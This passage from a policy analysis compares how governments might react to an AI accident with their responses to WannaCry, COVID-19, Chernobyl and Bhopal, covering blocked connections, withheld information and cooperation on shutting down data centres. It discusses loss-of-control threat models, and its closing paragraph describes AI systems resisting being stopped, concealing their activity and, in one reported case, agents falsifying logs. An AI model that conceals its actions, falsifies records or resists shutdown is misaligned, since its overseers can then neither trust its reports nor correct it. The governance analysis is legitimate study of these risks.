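WannaCry was a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. Wilkinson and colleagues report that it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million, and estimates of the worldwide cost reached about $8 billion. Investigators later attributed it to a group linked to North Korea. Defenders had the advantage of a fix that Microsoft had published two months earlier, and a researcher stopped the spread the same evening by buying an internet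 domain name. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little new international regulation followed, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with authority over the problem or a procedure ready to use.

Governments would probably respond to spreading AI agents by blocking connections, as they blocked travellers in 2020, but the blocks would probably delay the spread for less time. If the number of infected computers doubled every six hours, cutting traffic from the state of origin by 90% would delay the agents' arrival by about 20 hours, compared with about two weeks for a similar cut in travel early in the COVID-19 epidemic. A block on the state of origin also cannot work if the agents have already reached third countries. Foreign governments would gain much more from the developer's help, such as a description of the weaknesses the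 agents exploit and a way to recognise their copies.

The developer might not provide that help quickly, because it would have to reveal commercial secrets and possibly evidence against itself, and its government might regard some of the information as a military secret. China withheld data about early COVID-19 patients even though it was under less commercial pressure. The government of the state of origin would probably confirm whatever its neighbours could already see and keep back the rest.

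Rivals would probably not stay polite. One could run a campaign like the American military's against Chinese vaccines and falsely claim that the other side's security updates were dangerous, which would leave more computers open to the agents. Lawsuits would follow, as they did after Bhopal, because the company would be rich and easy to identify. Courts took more than four years to approve a settlement for Bhopal, so foreign victims could wait a long time for compensation.

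The prediction of blocked connections and mutual blame is fairly safe, since both help a government show voters that it is acting. The prediction about withheld information is weaker. Software, unlike a virus, can sometimes be repaired everywhere within hours, and a developer with a fix would gain from sharing it. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that quick coordination may be easier in narrow technical crises than in broad ones, because engineers can cooperate without waiting for their leaders.

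### A loss of control that spares nobody

None of the older disasters resembles a permanent loss of control. Every country suffered from COVID-19, but the great majority of people who caught it survived, and vaccines eventually reduced the danger. The 1918 influenza killed a much larger share of the world's population, but it ended. Historians can study these disasters because societies recovered from them.

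Reactions would matter only before the loss became permanent, and during that time the accident might look like one of the other two. Officials would have seen a few intrusions or an unexplained failure, and a developer would have assured them that the problem was under control. In January 2020 the evidence that COVID-19 spread between people was stronger than this, and China still took three weeks to confirm it. Most other governments did not prepare seriously until they had many cases of their own.

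Stopping the system by switching off data centres in many countries would be harder to organise than a lockdown. A country that locked down in 2020 protected its own people even if its neighbours did nothing, but a country that shut down its data centres would gain little if copies of the system kept running elsewhere. If ten governments had to cooperate and each independently had a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten would cooperate is about 35%. If only two had to cooperate, it would be 81%. The two-government case may be closer to the truth for the largest systems, because the companies and computers behind them are mostly in the United States and China. More governments would have to cooperate if the system were a published model that could run on ordinary machines.

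A shared danger of this kind gives rivals the strongest reason to act together, and the claim that loss of control threatens every state is most plausible here. But they might not believe in the danger until it was too late to act together. One of them would also have to go first, at great sacrifice, on evidence from a foreign company or a rival's intelligence service. Nobody can confidently predict what they would do. The older cases suggest only that governments act faster on damage at home than on warnings about damage elsewhere.

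### Where the comparison is weakest

The conclusions people draw from comparing AI with older disasters depend partly on which examples they choose. CNAS uses the history of nuclear power to argue against a backlash, while Chatham House uses an accident from that history to show that rivals can agree. Wilkinson and colleagues say they picked three crises partly because the responses differed, so their cases illustrate the possible responses but are poor evidence of how likely each one is. A list of famous disasters also leaves out dangers that rivals dealt with before those dangers became famous. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox during the Cold War.

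*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists three differences that other writers have found between the technologies: AI is software rather than physical material, it is advancing unusually fast, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear energy from the beginning. The review adds that an analogy can be useful even between unlike things, because it can show what to avoid. One example is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Its failure is a warning against rules that would lock in one country's lead. If American developers were ahead when an accident happened in China, a proposal to freeze AI development immediately afterward would invite suspicion in Beijing that it was meant to preserve their lead.

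The role of private companies probably matters most for predicting reactions. In 1986 the Soviet government owned the reactor, paid for the clean-up and decided when to tell the world. In an American AI accident, a company would know first and would suffer much of the immediate harm from disclosing it, and the government would have to get the facts from the company. Companies may also influence the rules that follow. According to Curi, AI executives accept that regulation has no chance of passing now but want to shape the laws American leaders will turn to after a catastrophe, and their planning concentrates on educating members of Congress. Coal and oil companies used Chernobyl against a competitor, whereas the industry responsible for an AI accident may have the most detailed proposals ready.

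An AI accident could also look like an attack, as in the *Foreign Policy* article's example, and a rival government's report that it was an accident may not be reliable. Suppose that one in twenty serious intrusions from the rival's territory is an accident, that the rival honestly reports 90% of accidents, and that it falsely reports an accident after 30% of deliberate attacks to avoid retaliation. Out of 1,000 intrusions, there would be 45 true reports and 285 false ones, so only about one report in seven would be true. If the rival had to supply records that were hard to fake, and false reports fell to 1% of attacks, more than four in five would be true. An alert channel between Washington and Beijing would therefore need technical evidence to be of much use. The older cases offer little experience of this because nobody doubted that Chernobyl was an accident.

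Finally, an AI system may resist attempts to stop it. Fallout and poisonous gas do not react to countermeasures. A virus can evolve around a vaccine, but it has no information about what doctors are planning. An AI system might have such information, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs. Most estimates from the older cases, such as how long a travel ban delays an outbreak or how likely outsiders are to discover a secret, assume that the hazard does nothing to change them. If a system conceals its activity, the chance of discovery could be lower than in any of those cases, and the first reports could underestimate the damage even if the developer and its government were completely honest.
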